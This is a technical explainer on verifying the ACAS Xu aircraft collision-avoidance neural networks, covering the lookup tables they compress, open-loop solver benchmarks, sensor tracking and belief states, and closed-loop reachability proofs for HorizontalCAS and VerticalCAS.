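# Verifying ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks under sensor and state-estimation uncertainty

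## What is ACAS Xu, and what did the neural networks replace?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) is an onboard system that steers an unmanned aircraft away from other traffic in the last minute or so before a potential collision. Flight planning and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart, and ACAS Xu acts independently of both as the final layer of protection. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder, which may or may not carry a system of its own. Every second, ACAS Xu issues an advisory, which is either "clear of conflict" or a command to manoeuvre. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically.

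In the 2010s, researchers compressed an early version of ACAS Xu's turning logic into a set of small neural networks. These networks have since become a standard test case for mathematically proving that a neural network behaves as it should.

### The ACAS X family and its standard

Airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose current version is TCAS II. Regulators mandated it after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic as a collection of heuristic rules. TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity, compares the time to closest approach and the miss distance with thresholds, and picks a climb or a descent. By one estimate they cite, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft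 carries it, and about 62 if both do and both respond. But it alerts too often in dense traffic, and its rules interact so closely that even a small change requires extensive analysis. In the early 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support the successor that became ACAS X.

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that share a method but are designed for different aircraft. ACAS Xa is the replacement for TCAS II on large crewed aircraft and selects from the same vertical advisories. Many unmanned aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so ACAS Xu uses gentler vertical advisories and compensates with turns. It was tested on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the test as successful.

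The technical standard for ACAS Xu dates from December 2020. RTCA published the American version, DO-386, as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), and EUROCAE published the European version, ED-275, under the same title (2020). The second volume of ED-275 divides the algorithm into two modules. The surveillance and tracking module (STM) detects nearby aircraft and tracks their positions, and the threat resolution module (TRM) identifies threats and chooses the advisory. The TRM has a vertical part, for climbs and descents, and a horizontal part, for left and right turns. The neural networks imitate only the horizontal part.

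DO-386 has been published, but it does not yet provide a route to approval. The FAA (2025) planned to reference it in TSO-C211a, a technical standard order that sets requirements for detect-and-avoid equipment on aircraft. A draft of the order was open for public comment until 31 December 2025, and the FAA planned to complete it on 18 March 2026. The performance standard for ACAS Xr, another member of the ACAS X family, was still in preparation at that point.

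### How the table arises

TCAS consists of rules that engineers wrote. The core of ACAS X is a table of numbers that a computer optimised using a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for what happens.

In the horizontal logic, seven variables make up the state:

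- the distance ρ from ownship to intruder
- the bearing θ of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the ownship's heading
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- tau, the time in seconds until vertical separation is lost
- the previous advisory

Tau represents the vertical situation with one number, which keeps the problem small enough to solve. The five actions are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

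The probabilities represent uncertainty about the future. Katz and colleagues explain that the designers assume the intruder accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalties reflect the designers' priorities, with a large penalty for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They need careful tuning, because a system with too small a penalty for alerts would alert constantly.

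Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards in time. The computation starts where a collision is imminent, assigns values to those states, and steps back one moment at a time. At each step it applies the rule

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P is the probability of arriving in state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action a′ available there. Q(s, a) is therefore the total reward to expect from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The table stores Q for every state on a grid and every advisory. In flight the system looks up the five scores and picks the best advisory. (Some authors store costs instead of rewards, in which case the lowest number wins. The networks described below follow that convention.)

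The resulting policy can seem counterintuitive. In a simplified vertical example that Katz and colleagues plot, the optimal action in one region close to the intruder is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would avert the collision and an alert would only add a penalty. The policy is optimal on average under the model, so it does not guarantee that no collision occurs.

The Markov decision process also assumes that the current state is known exactly. In operation the state is uncertain, so the STM supplies a belief state, which is a weighted set of possible states. ACAS Xu takes the weighted average of the table's scores over that set before choosing an advisory.

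### Why anyone wanted to compress it

A grid over seven variables needs many points. Julian and colleagues report that dynamic programming for the early horizontal logic produced hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 GB.

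The developers wanted something that would run on avionics already in service, because certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. They set a target of under 120 MB, although modern hardware can easily hold 2 GB.

The tables have since grown. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five horizontal tables, one for each previous advisory. Each takes up 944 MB and covers nearly 90 million states, for a total of about 4.7 GB and 450 million states. The 2 GB and 5 GB figures in the literature refer to different generations of the table.

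### The 45 prototype networks

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to reproduce the early table. It took the seven state variables as input, returned five scores and needed only 2.4 MB. Training was difficult because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a network can approximate every score well and still recommend the wrong advisory. They therefore used an asymmetric error measure, which penalises the network more heavily for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others. The network preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with this measure, compared with 72–74% with an ordinary squared error.

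The large network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup, which matters because the system may have to process up to 30 intruders within one second. The prototype networks are 45 small networks that replaced it, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine discrete values of tau. At each step, the controller uses the previous advisory and tau to select a network, feeds it the other five variables (ρ, θ, ψ and the two speeds), and gets five scores.

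In the version that became the benchmark, each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. (The 2018 paper gives 45 neurons per layer, so its networks differ from the benchmark files.) All 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

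In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues led to an NMAC with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. An earlier version of the array was clearly worse than the table, at 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, until the team changed the training data. Matching the table on average over simulated encounters does not rule out bad behaviour in particular situations.

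Boniol and colleagues looked for such places by comparing five of the prototype networks with their own tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table returns clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of states where it commands a turn. They treat the gap as a weakness of neural approximation. Part of it may instead arise because the networks learned from an early table with nine values of tau, while the comparison used a larger one with ten. Whatever the cause, the prototype networks approximate the current tables poorly in states where the ownship has to turn.

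The same paper also weakens the original case for networks. Boniol and colleagues encoded the advisories of all five tables exactly in about 12 MB, far below the old 120 MB target, using binary decision diagrams (graphs that merge repeated patterns of yes-or-no tests). However, the diagrams keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine results for several intruders and to average over a belief state, so the exact encoding does not yet replace the tables when the state is uncertain.

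### Three systems under similar names

"ACAS Xu" can refer to any of three systems, and papers on neural network verification often don't specify which. A result about one does not carry over to the others.

The standardised ACAS Xu is the complete system specified in DO-386 and ED-275, including its tracker, vertical and horizontal logic, and lookup tables. The prototype networks approximate only the horizontal table from an early version of that system. HorizontalCAS is a simplified open-source system inspired by early ACAS Xu, with its own tables and smaller networks. Researchers have obtained closed-loop proofs for HorizontalCAS, but these do not directly apply to the prototype networks or the standard.

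No aircraft is known to fly with a neural network version of ACAS Xu. The 2020 standard relies on lookup tables. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented, and in 2025 Katz and colleagues wrote that recent work "has explored" compressing the table with neural networks. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues call the networks an alternative design in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). A flaw in the prototype networks is therefore not evidence of a flaw in any operating aircraft.

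### What an open-loop property establishes

Simulation can test millions of encounters, but the networks accept continuous inputs, so no finite number of tests can cover them all. This limitation motivated *Reluplex* (2017), a paper by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues that introduced a solver of the same name and made the prototype networks a well-known benchmark. The solver checks open-loop properties, which are statements about what a network outputs in a single run, for every input in a given set.

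Property 5, a typical case, requires the network to advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. To check it, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the specified ranges for which some other advisory has the best score. The property is false if Reluplex finds one, but if it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in those ranges, including the infinitely many that have not been simulated.

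The search is hard because each ReLU has two modes, on and off. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which the long-established simplex algorithm handles well. With 300 ReLUs, however, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Reluplex extends simplex so that a ReLU's input and output may temporarily disagree, and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs fail. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the remaining ones often settled their modes without further splitting. Property 5 took a little over five hours and 58,914 splits on a single network, and the solver found no counterexample. (The implementation used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding error leaves a small gap in the guarantee.)

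Not all ten properties had this result. For property 8, which concerns large vertical separation after a weak left advisory, the solver found an input where the network's output differs from the lookup table's. The solver ran out of time on property 7. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the logic is designed to favour repeating its previous advisory.

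The benchmark is still in use nearly a decade later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification tools whose regular track includes the benchmark. It has 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Tools get 116 seconds per instance, whereas some of the original checks took days. The networks are now small for the field, with about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest convolutional network in the same competition has 138 million.

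Solving all 186 instances would still not show that the ownship avoids the intruder, because the properties constrain the advisories, not the distance between the aircraft, which determines whether an NMAC occurs. Suppose the two aircraft are flying head-on, the ownship at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, the speeds that Clavière and colleagues assume. A strong turn needs a little over five seconds to move the ownship 500 ft sideways, during which the aircraft close by roughly 6,800 ft. If the first strong turn comes at 3,000 ft, the advisory may be the right one, but the ownship will have moved less than 100 ft sideways when they meet. Whether an earlier advisory came in time depends on the networks' outputs over the preceding seconds, and an open-loop property covers only one second.

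The sequence of advisories also matters because each one changes the ownship's path, and therefore the next input, and helps select which of the 45 networks runs next. Two networks can each satisfy their own properties and still produce alternating left and right advisories whose turns cancel out.

It is also unclear whether the properties are the right ones. When Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten against their tables, four failed for at least one previous advisory. One of these was property 5, which fails when the previous advisory is a weak or strong right turn. Property 8, which the network violates, holds in the tables. Because the networks were meant to reproduce the tables, proving or disproving a property does not by itself show whether a network is safe.

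The Reluplex team acknowledged this limit and left for future work the task of verifying that following the networks' advisories "indeed leads to collision avoidance". That requires a closed-loop proof, which covers the network and the motion of both aircraft together over a whole encounter. Clavière and colleagues took up the problem in 2020 and noted that no such proof existed for the prototype networks.

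## How does a sensor reading become an input to the avoidance logic?

A closed-loop proof needs a description of what the controller receives each second. In flight, ACAS Xu's sensors provide only partial and noisy reports of the intruder's position. The surveillance and tracking module (STM) turns these reports into a belief state for the threat resolution module (TRM). Attempts to verify the prototype networks usually give each network a single state rather than a belief state.

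### Separating the tracker from the threat logic

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the rules in TCAS assume surveillance by transponder and make strong assumptions about its errors. Adding a new sensor therefore means revisiting the rules.

ACAS X separates tracking from threat logic with a fixed interface. In the FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012), the STM does all the tracking, and the TRM accepts tracked states but no raw measurements. The same threat logic can then work with any sensor, or mix of sensors, that meets a minimum performance requirement, which the FAA called "plug and play surveillance". Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports a talk by the FAA contractor Michael Castle, who explained that the STM converts each sensor's proprietary format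 into a common one, so even sensors not yet invented should be compatible. The plan for the first flight test in 2013 used this separation to pair the new threat logic with existing TCAS surveillance hardware, so that any change in performance would come from the logic alone.

The two modules still affect each other's performance. A new sensor doesn't change the data format, but it changes the spread of possible states and therefore which advisories the TRM selects. Castle said in June 2014 that the latest of twelve development runs was the first in which the team had tried to tune ACAS X with ADS-B data.

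### From reports to tracks

Suppose an intruder is crossing ahead of the ownship from left to right. It carries both a transponder and ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), so the ownship has two sources of information about it.

The transponder replies when the ownship interrogates it. As Katz and colleagues describe, the time the reply takes to arrive gives the range, and the message contains the altitude, rounded to fixed steps. Bearing is harder to obtain, because the ownship has to estimate it from differences in the strength and phase of the received signal, and the errors tend to persist from one reply to the next. Interrogations use radio frequencies that air traffic control needs, so TCAS sends them only once every five seconds until the threat level is high enough for one per second.

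With ADS-B, the intruder determines its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it, along with other data, without being interrogated. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so ACAS Xu can use radar or cameras to detect them.

The STM has to convert these reports into the inputs the horizontal logic needs: the range, the bearing, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds and tau. The transponder reply described above contains neither heading nor speed, so the STM infers both from how range and bearing change over several seconds. Errors in bearing therefore cause errors in the heading and speed estimates.

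Tau depends on altitudes and vertical rates. If the ownship is level and the intruder is 500 ft above it, descending at 20 ft/s, the vertical gap shrinks to 100 ft in 20 seconds, so tau is 20 seconds. If the STM estimates the descent at 25 ft/s, it calculates a tau of 16 seconds instead. Because tau helps select which of the 45 prototype networks runs, a vertical error can cause a different network to run.

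The STM filters the reports over time to form a track for each source. A filter alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts where the intruder could be now, given where it could have been a second ago, and then shifts weight towards the states that best fit the new measurement. In a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory that proposed the general approach behind ACAS X, Kochenderfer (2010) writes the step as

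b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the weight on state s before the update, a is the latest advisory and o is the new measurement. The sum over all earlier states gives the prediction. Multiplying by Pr(o | s′), the probability of this measurement if the true state were s′, corrects the prediction. Suppose the prediction gives a weight of 0.5 each to two states, one with the intruder slightly left of the nose and the other slightly right. If the new measurement is 1.5 times as probable in the first state, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

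A Kalman filter performs this update efficiently under certain assumptions about motion and measurement errors. The standard version doesn't suit range and bearing well, because converting them into positions involves sines and cosines. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu uses an unscented Kalman filter, which represents the uncertainty with a few chosen points and passes each one through the exact equations. Its output is a set of weighted samples. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the samples move closer together as the estimate becomes more certain.

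TCAS also filters its measurements, but its trackers output one estimate without weights, so its rules have to compensate. For example, TCAS issues no advisory when an intruder's track is highly uncertain.

The crossing intruder now has a transponder track and an ADS-B track. The STM has to associate both with the same aircraft, or the TRM would process one intruder as two. It matches tracks by aircraft identification where available, and otherwise by a measure of the distance between them. It then selects the best source for each aircraft and passes on that source's information.

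In 2012 the FAA expected a central filter to combine inputs from several sources into one estimate, but in 2025 Katz and colleagues described a system that selects the best source instead. The estimate can therefore jump when the best source changes, even if neither aircraft has done anything unusual. This means that how the tracker's errors change over time matters for any proof about a whole encounter.

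### Why ADS-B needs a second opinion

The accuracy of an ADS-B position depends on the intruder's equipment, and a faulty receiver can produce a correctly formatted message with the wrong position. Katz and colleagues write that ACAS X must therefore validate ADS-B by transponder interrogation before using it for collision avoidance. The ownship measures the intruder's range from the reply, so it can detect a broadcast position at a very different range. The check is weaker for a position at the right distance but in the wrong direction, because transponder bearing measurements are poor.

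The FAA's 2012 document adds that validation keeps collision avoidance independent of normal separation. If both relied on the same broadcast, a single wrong position could make both fail. The FAA also wanted to keep interrogation for compatibility with TCAS and for intruders that broadcast nothing.

Even with validation, ADS-B lets the ownship send far fewer interrogations than it would need without the broadcasts. Older equipment benefits less. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, some TCAS units use ADS-B to help track distant traffic but switch to transponder surveillance alone well before they issue an advisory.

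The rule did not extend to ACAS Xp, a passive version the FAA planned for small aircraft, which would rely on ADS-B and make no interrogations. The FAA's list of the protection each pairing of aircraft would get marks some ACAS Xp advisories as "unvalidated".

### Two kinds of uncertainty, handled at different times

Katz and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about where the aircraft will go next (outcome uncertainty) from uncertainty about where they are now (state uncertainty). Developers account for outcome uncertainty when they compute the ACAS X table, and the onboard system accounts for state uncertainty when it looks up an advisory.

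The transition probabilities in the Markov decision process represent outcome uncertainty, which affects the resulting policy. In a simplified vertical example, the best action is sometimes to wait when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and still some distance away. Random motion may soon put one aircraft above the other, and an early alert could commit the ownship to the wrong direction. No engineer wrote a rule for this delay, and TCAS has no such rule. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

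State uncertainty would be much harder to build into the table. The table would need an entry for each possible distribution of weights over the states, instead of one per state. With ten states and weights in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 distributions, and the real tables have millions of states.

The general problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Some algorithms solve it approximately by planning over a sample of distributions, but Kochenderfer's 2010 report describes them as suited to problems of small to moderate size. The report adopts a shortcut called QMDP, which keeps the table computed for known states and averages its scores in flight. For belief samples s_i with weights w_i, it chooses the advisory a with the best value of

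Σ w_i · Q(s_i, a)

A sample rarely falls exactly on a grid point. Katz and colleagues describe multilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the scores at the corners of the surrounding grid cell, while Julian and colleagues used the nearest grid point for the early horizontal table. Interpolation requires scores because advisories such as "strong left" and "strong right" can't be averaged. Kochenderfer (2011) makes this point about interpolation in a follow-up report, and it applies equally to averaging over a belief state.

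Before the final choice, ACAS X adds online costs, which adjust for factors the table leaves out. For example, they can rule out a turn that conflicts with another equipped aircraft's manoeuvre.

### A worked example

The intruder is again crossing from left to right, and the belief state has two samples. The intruder is 10 degrees left of the ownship's nose in sample A and 10 degrees right in sample B. The following costs are illustrative and do not come from any ACAS X table; lower is better.

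| | Weight | Turn left | No turn | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.6 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Sample B | 0.4 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Expected cost | | 58 | 60 | 42 |

The expected cost of a left turn is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58. The same calculation gives 60 for no turn and 42 for a right turn, so the system turns right.

Now suppose the tracker passed on only the average position. The weighted average of the bearings is 2 degrees left of the nose, which is a third state with its own table entry. An intruder there is about to cross the nose, and a left turn would take the ownship behind it. The costs there might be 30 for left, 80 for no turn and 50 for right. A lookup at the average position would then choose left, which has a cost of 90 if the true state is sample A, the more likely of the two samples.

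The discrepancy arises because the score at the average position need not equal the average of the samples' scores. The two are equal if the scores vary linearly across the region the samples cover. They tend to differ when the samples are far apart or the scores change sharply between them, as may happen near a boundary between left and right turns. The effect would usually be smaller than in this example, because a real filter has more samples and typically places one at the average.

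The prototype networks use ReLU neurons, so each network is linear within any region of inputs where every neuron stays either active or inactive. If all the samples fall in one such region, running the network once on their average gives exactly the same scores as averaging the scores from each sample. The two methods can differ only when the samples fall in different regions or when their values of tau select different networks.

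### What QMDP assumes about the next second

QMDP plans as if all state uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Lowering the cost of "no turn" in the example from 60 to 40 in both samples shows the effect. The expected costs become 58, 40 and 42, so the system chooses "no turn", although that is not the best action in either sample.

Waiting may be sensible, but its expected cost is higher than 40. The table's costs are calculated as if the state were always known, so the cost of waiting is based on the ownship turning right a second later in sample A, or left in sample B, if that is best. If the next measurement leaves the two samples about equally plausible, the better turn will still be unclear, and the ownship will have a second less in which to make it.

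QMDP also places no value on an action's ability to improve the state estimate. Kochenderfer's 2010 report acknowledges that the method tends to fail where particular actions greatly reduce uncertainty, but argues that this matters little for collision avoidance because the choice of advisory has a negligible effect on what a TCAS sensor or ADS-B can measure. That seems reasonable for those two sources, but it is less clear for cameras, which ACAS Xu can also use. A single camera measures direction much better than distance, and a turn by the ownship can help determine the distance by changing the viewing angle.

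The 2010 report suggested comparing QMDP with algorithms that plan over distributions. Kochenderfer's 2011 report instead compared it with TCAS, in simulations with noisy measurements of range, bearing and altitude. Holland and colleagues later wrote that, in empirical studies, accounting for state uncertainty significantly improved robustness. Such results support using weighted samples rather than a single estimate, but a comparison with TCAS can't show how much worse QMDP is than the best possible policy.

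### What the network studies leave out

Julian and colleagues designed their networks to work with weighted samples. They rejected a training method that would have taught the network only which advisory scores best, because averaging over samples requires accurate scores. Their computing-time estimate also allows for several samples per intruder. With many intruders and some lookahead, the total is hundreds of network evaluations per second.

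Their asymmetric error measure suits this aim less well because it favours errors that overrate the best advisory and underrate the others. The paper notes that small errors of this kind do not change the choice at a single state. They can change the choice when scores are combined in a weighted average, because an exaggerated preference at one sample can outweigh a real preference at another. The exaggerated gaps between scores also made the network's choices harder to adjust with online costs, so the team had to change the training to compensate.

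The 10 million simulated encounters in that study included sensor noise, but the paper does not specify whether each advisory came from a weighted average. The study is the only known network study whose design includes belief samples, and its evidence is statistical.

Verification studies describe a simpler controller that takes a single state as input. Clavière and colleagues define the advisory as a function of the previous advisory and six variables that describe the encounter. Boniol and colleagues, who work with the tables, use one seven-dimensional state. Work on HorizontalCAS also uses a single state. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a controller that chooses the advisory with the highest score, given the current states of the two aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) draws on tools that bound a network's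 outputs over a set of inputs, but each input is still a single state. No published proof appears to cover a network whose scores are averaged over belief samples.

A set of inputs and a belief state both contain many possible states, but a proof over a set covers the network's advisory for each state separately, whereas ACAS Xu combines all the samples to issue one advisory. In the modified example, the two samples give "right" and "left" when checked separately, but their weighted average gives "no turn". A proof that covered only left and right turns would therefore miss the advisory ACAS Xu issues.

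Part of this gap is easy to close. If a proof shows that the same advisory has the best score at every state in a region, then that advisory also has the best average score for any set of samples inside the region, whatever their weights. If different advisories score best in different parts of the region, listing them is not enough to determine which has the best average, but any bounds on the scores across the region also apply to their weighted averages. A verifier could therefore cover the averaging step without modelling the weights, provided that the analysis includes every network that the samples' values of tau could select. The verifier would still have to show that the STM's samples all lie within the region, which depends on the sensors and tracking.

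The omission also limits what we can conclude from a failure. If a researcher gives a prototype network one slightly wrong position and the aircraft collide, the collision is a counterexample for a controller that accepts one position. The table-based ACAS Xu might have weighted several possible positions and chosen a different turn, or it might have made the same mistake.

EUROCAE's standard covers both modules, so a proof about the standardised system would have to include the filters, the track matching, the choice of source and the weighted lookup. A proof that assumes perfect sensors leaves out all of these and reduces the belief state to a single sample at the true state, with a weight of 1.

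## How does a closed-loop proof work when the sensors are assumed perfect?

A closed-loop proof that assumes perfect sensors can ignore measurement error, because the network receives the true state every second. It must still account for uncertainty in the initial state, because nobody knows in advance where an encounter will start.

Covering a range of states is easy to confuse with allowing for sensor error, because both involve a range of possible states. For example, a proof might cover every intruder between 20,000 and 20,100 ft ahead. With perfect sensors, an intruder at 20,050 ft always produces an input of exactly 20,050 ft. With a measurement error of up to 50 ft, the same intruder could produce any input from 20,000 to 20,100 ft, and the error could be different a second later.

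Most proofs that assume perfect sensors use forward reachability, which computes all the states an encounter could reach after one second, then after two, and so on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) described the method in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* and tested it on VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that issues climb and descent advisories. Later that year they applied it to HorizontalCAS in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, and a journal version followed in 2021.

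### Moving cells forward in time

The method divides the state space into small boxes, or cells. In HorizontalCAS, a cell covers a small range of intruder positions and one degree of relative heading. The algorithm starts with the set of cells where an encounter could begin and then repeats four steps:

1. For each cell in the set, find every advisory that the network gives somewhere in that cell.
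2. For each of those advisories, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
3. Put every cell that overlaps one of these regions into the new set.
4. Stop if the new set contains an NMAC, or if it is the same as the old one. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If R(t) is the set of reachable cells after t seconds, A(c) the set of possible advisories in cell c, and F(c, a) the region that the aircraft could reach from c under advisory a, then

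R(t + 1) = all cells that overlap F(c, a) for some c in R(t) and some a in A(c)

Step 1 is to check whether any input in a given cell gives a given advisory the best score. Reluplex can answer open-loop questions like this, but Julian and Kochenderfer mostly used ReluVal, which is faster. ReluVal carries bounds on the inputs through the network layer by layer, and splits the cell into smaller pieces if the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

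Sampling a few points per cell can miss an advisory, though it would be simpler. Julian and Kochenderfer compared sampling with two verification tools, ReluVal and Reluplex, on the mountain car, a textbook problem in which an underpowered car has to rock between two hills to reach the top. They sampled 100 points in each of 341,523 cells and missed one action that ReluVal found. ReluVal took 73 seconds, and Reluplex took almost 16 hours.

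Step 2 involves only the motion of the aircraft. Take a VerticalCAS cell in which a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. Suppose the network always advises a descent there, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft/s², the value the later VerticalCAS proof uses for an initial descent. Over the next second, this acceleration lowers the ownship by 6.1 ft, while its existing climb raises it by 0 to 2 ft. The gap is then between 204.1 and 216.1 ft. If the nearby cells cover 200–210 ft and 210–220 ft, this range overlaps both, so both go into the new set.

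The second stopping rule extends the proof beyond the seconds the computer has worked through. In HorizontalCAS, tau counts down to zero and stays there, and from then on only horizontal separation prevents an NMAC. If the set doesn't change from one second to the next at tau = 0, every later step starts from the same cells and must give the same result. The set could in principle cycle through several patterns instead of settling, but Julian and Kochenderfer report that it settled in all their collision-avoidance experiments.

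### Why only a "safe" verdict is conclusive

In the example above, the true range of gaps after one second is 12 ft wide, but the two cells in the new set cover 20 ft, so the algorithm has added states that the aircraft can't reach. It adds more when different parts of a cell produce different advisories, because it assumes that any point in the cell could produce any of them. It also adds more when an aircraft turns, because it encloses a curved set of positions in a box.

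These approximations only add states, so the result is an over-approximation that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If it contains no NMAC, no real encounter that satisfies the assumptions can end in one. If it does contain an NMAC, the cause may be a real trajectory or one of the added states. The algorithm returns "unsafe" in both cases, so that verdict means only that the proof failed.

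Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the mountain car's control input and proved that the car always reaches the top if the disturbance is no larger than 0.25. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the car, and the car still reached the top for every disturbance below 0.5. The method gives no proof for disturbances between 0.25 and 0.5, although the simulations found no failures in that range.

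Smaller cells reduce the error, but their number grows quickly, especially with more state variables. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used small cells near the ownship and larger ones elsewhere.

### The HorizontalCAS proof

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of tau. Each has 125 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in a prototype network. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the inputs into 74.1 million cells and checked all five advisories in every cell for every network. That required 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 CPU-hours, or about 18,000 queries per second on one processor.

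The starting set contains every cell at tau = 80 seconds, including those where the intruder is directly above or below the ownship. At each later step, the algorithm also adds the cells at the edge of the sensing range, in case an intruder arrives there with less time left. As tau falls, the turns commanded by the networks leave a region around the ownship that contains no cells from the set. This region covers the whole NMAC zone when tau reaches zero, and the set stops changing 115 seconds later. The proved separation is 1,046 ft, more than twice the 500 ft that defines an NMAC.

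Clavière and colleagues object that this method is not fully sound because it checks the aircraft only at whole seconds. They are right, but the safety margin here is large enough to allow for the unchecked time. At the speeds in the proof, the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so the aircraft stay at least about 850 ft apart between checks.

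The assumptions about speed and motion are more restrictive. The ownship flies at exactly 200 ft/s and the intruder at exactly 185 ft/s (about 118 and 110 knots). The prototype networks receive the intruder's position as range and bearing, but Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks for the proof that receive it as Cartesian coordinates, x and y. They made this change because the bounds on the aircraft's motion were much looser in range and bearing.

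The proof also needs narrower limits on turning than the table does. When Julian and Kochenderfer computed the table, they let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction, and the ownship at up to 1.5 degrees per second when clear of conflict. Dynamic programming gives unlikely turns little weight, but a proof has to cover them as fully as likely ones. For the proof, they therefore assigned each aircraft a single turn rate for each situation and allowed a deviation of up to δ (delta) on either side. With δ = 0, the intruder flies straight, the ownship flies straight when clear of conflict, and weak and strong turns are exactly 1.5 and 3.5 degrees per second.

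The 1,046 ft result holds for δ = 0. With a slightly larger δ, the reachable set included an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alert more often, but they avoid NMACs at δ = 0.2 degrees per second, a rate at which an intruder would take seven and a half minutes to turn 90 degrees.

The proof failed when the two aircraft had equal speeds. An intruder that follows the ownship at the same speed and heading never gets closer, but rounding outwards to whole cells can add a slightly closer position at each step of the computation, and these positions eventually reach the NMAC zone. In the original proof, the ownship is 15 ft/s faster, which probably offsets this error. Finer cells might solve this, but they would not help against an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship,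 because it could chase the ownship into an NMAC. The proof therefore does not cover a slow drone that meets a faster aircraft.

Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how late the system can begin to act. They excluded intruders that start inside a circle around and ahead of the ownship, and checked whether all others were safe. The proof succeeded when the ownship could fly straight for 24 seconds and still be at least 2,000 ft from any intruder that started outside the circle. It failed when that time was 20 seconds. If a sensor first detected an intruder inside the 24-second circle, the proof would not cover the encounter, even if every later measurement were exact.

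### VerticalCAS and the delayed pilot

VerticalCAS is easier to verify because vertical motion follows simple linear equations. Its tau is the time until horizontal separation is lost, and its nine networks select among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". The proofs assume the intruder stays level. In the first proof, Reluplex ran 32.8 million queries in 175 CPU-hours, while in the later one ReluVal ran 52.5 million in 5.5 CPU-hours.

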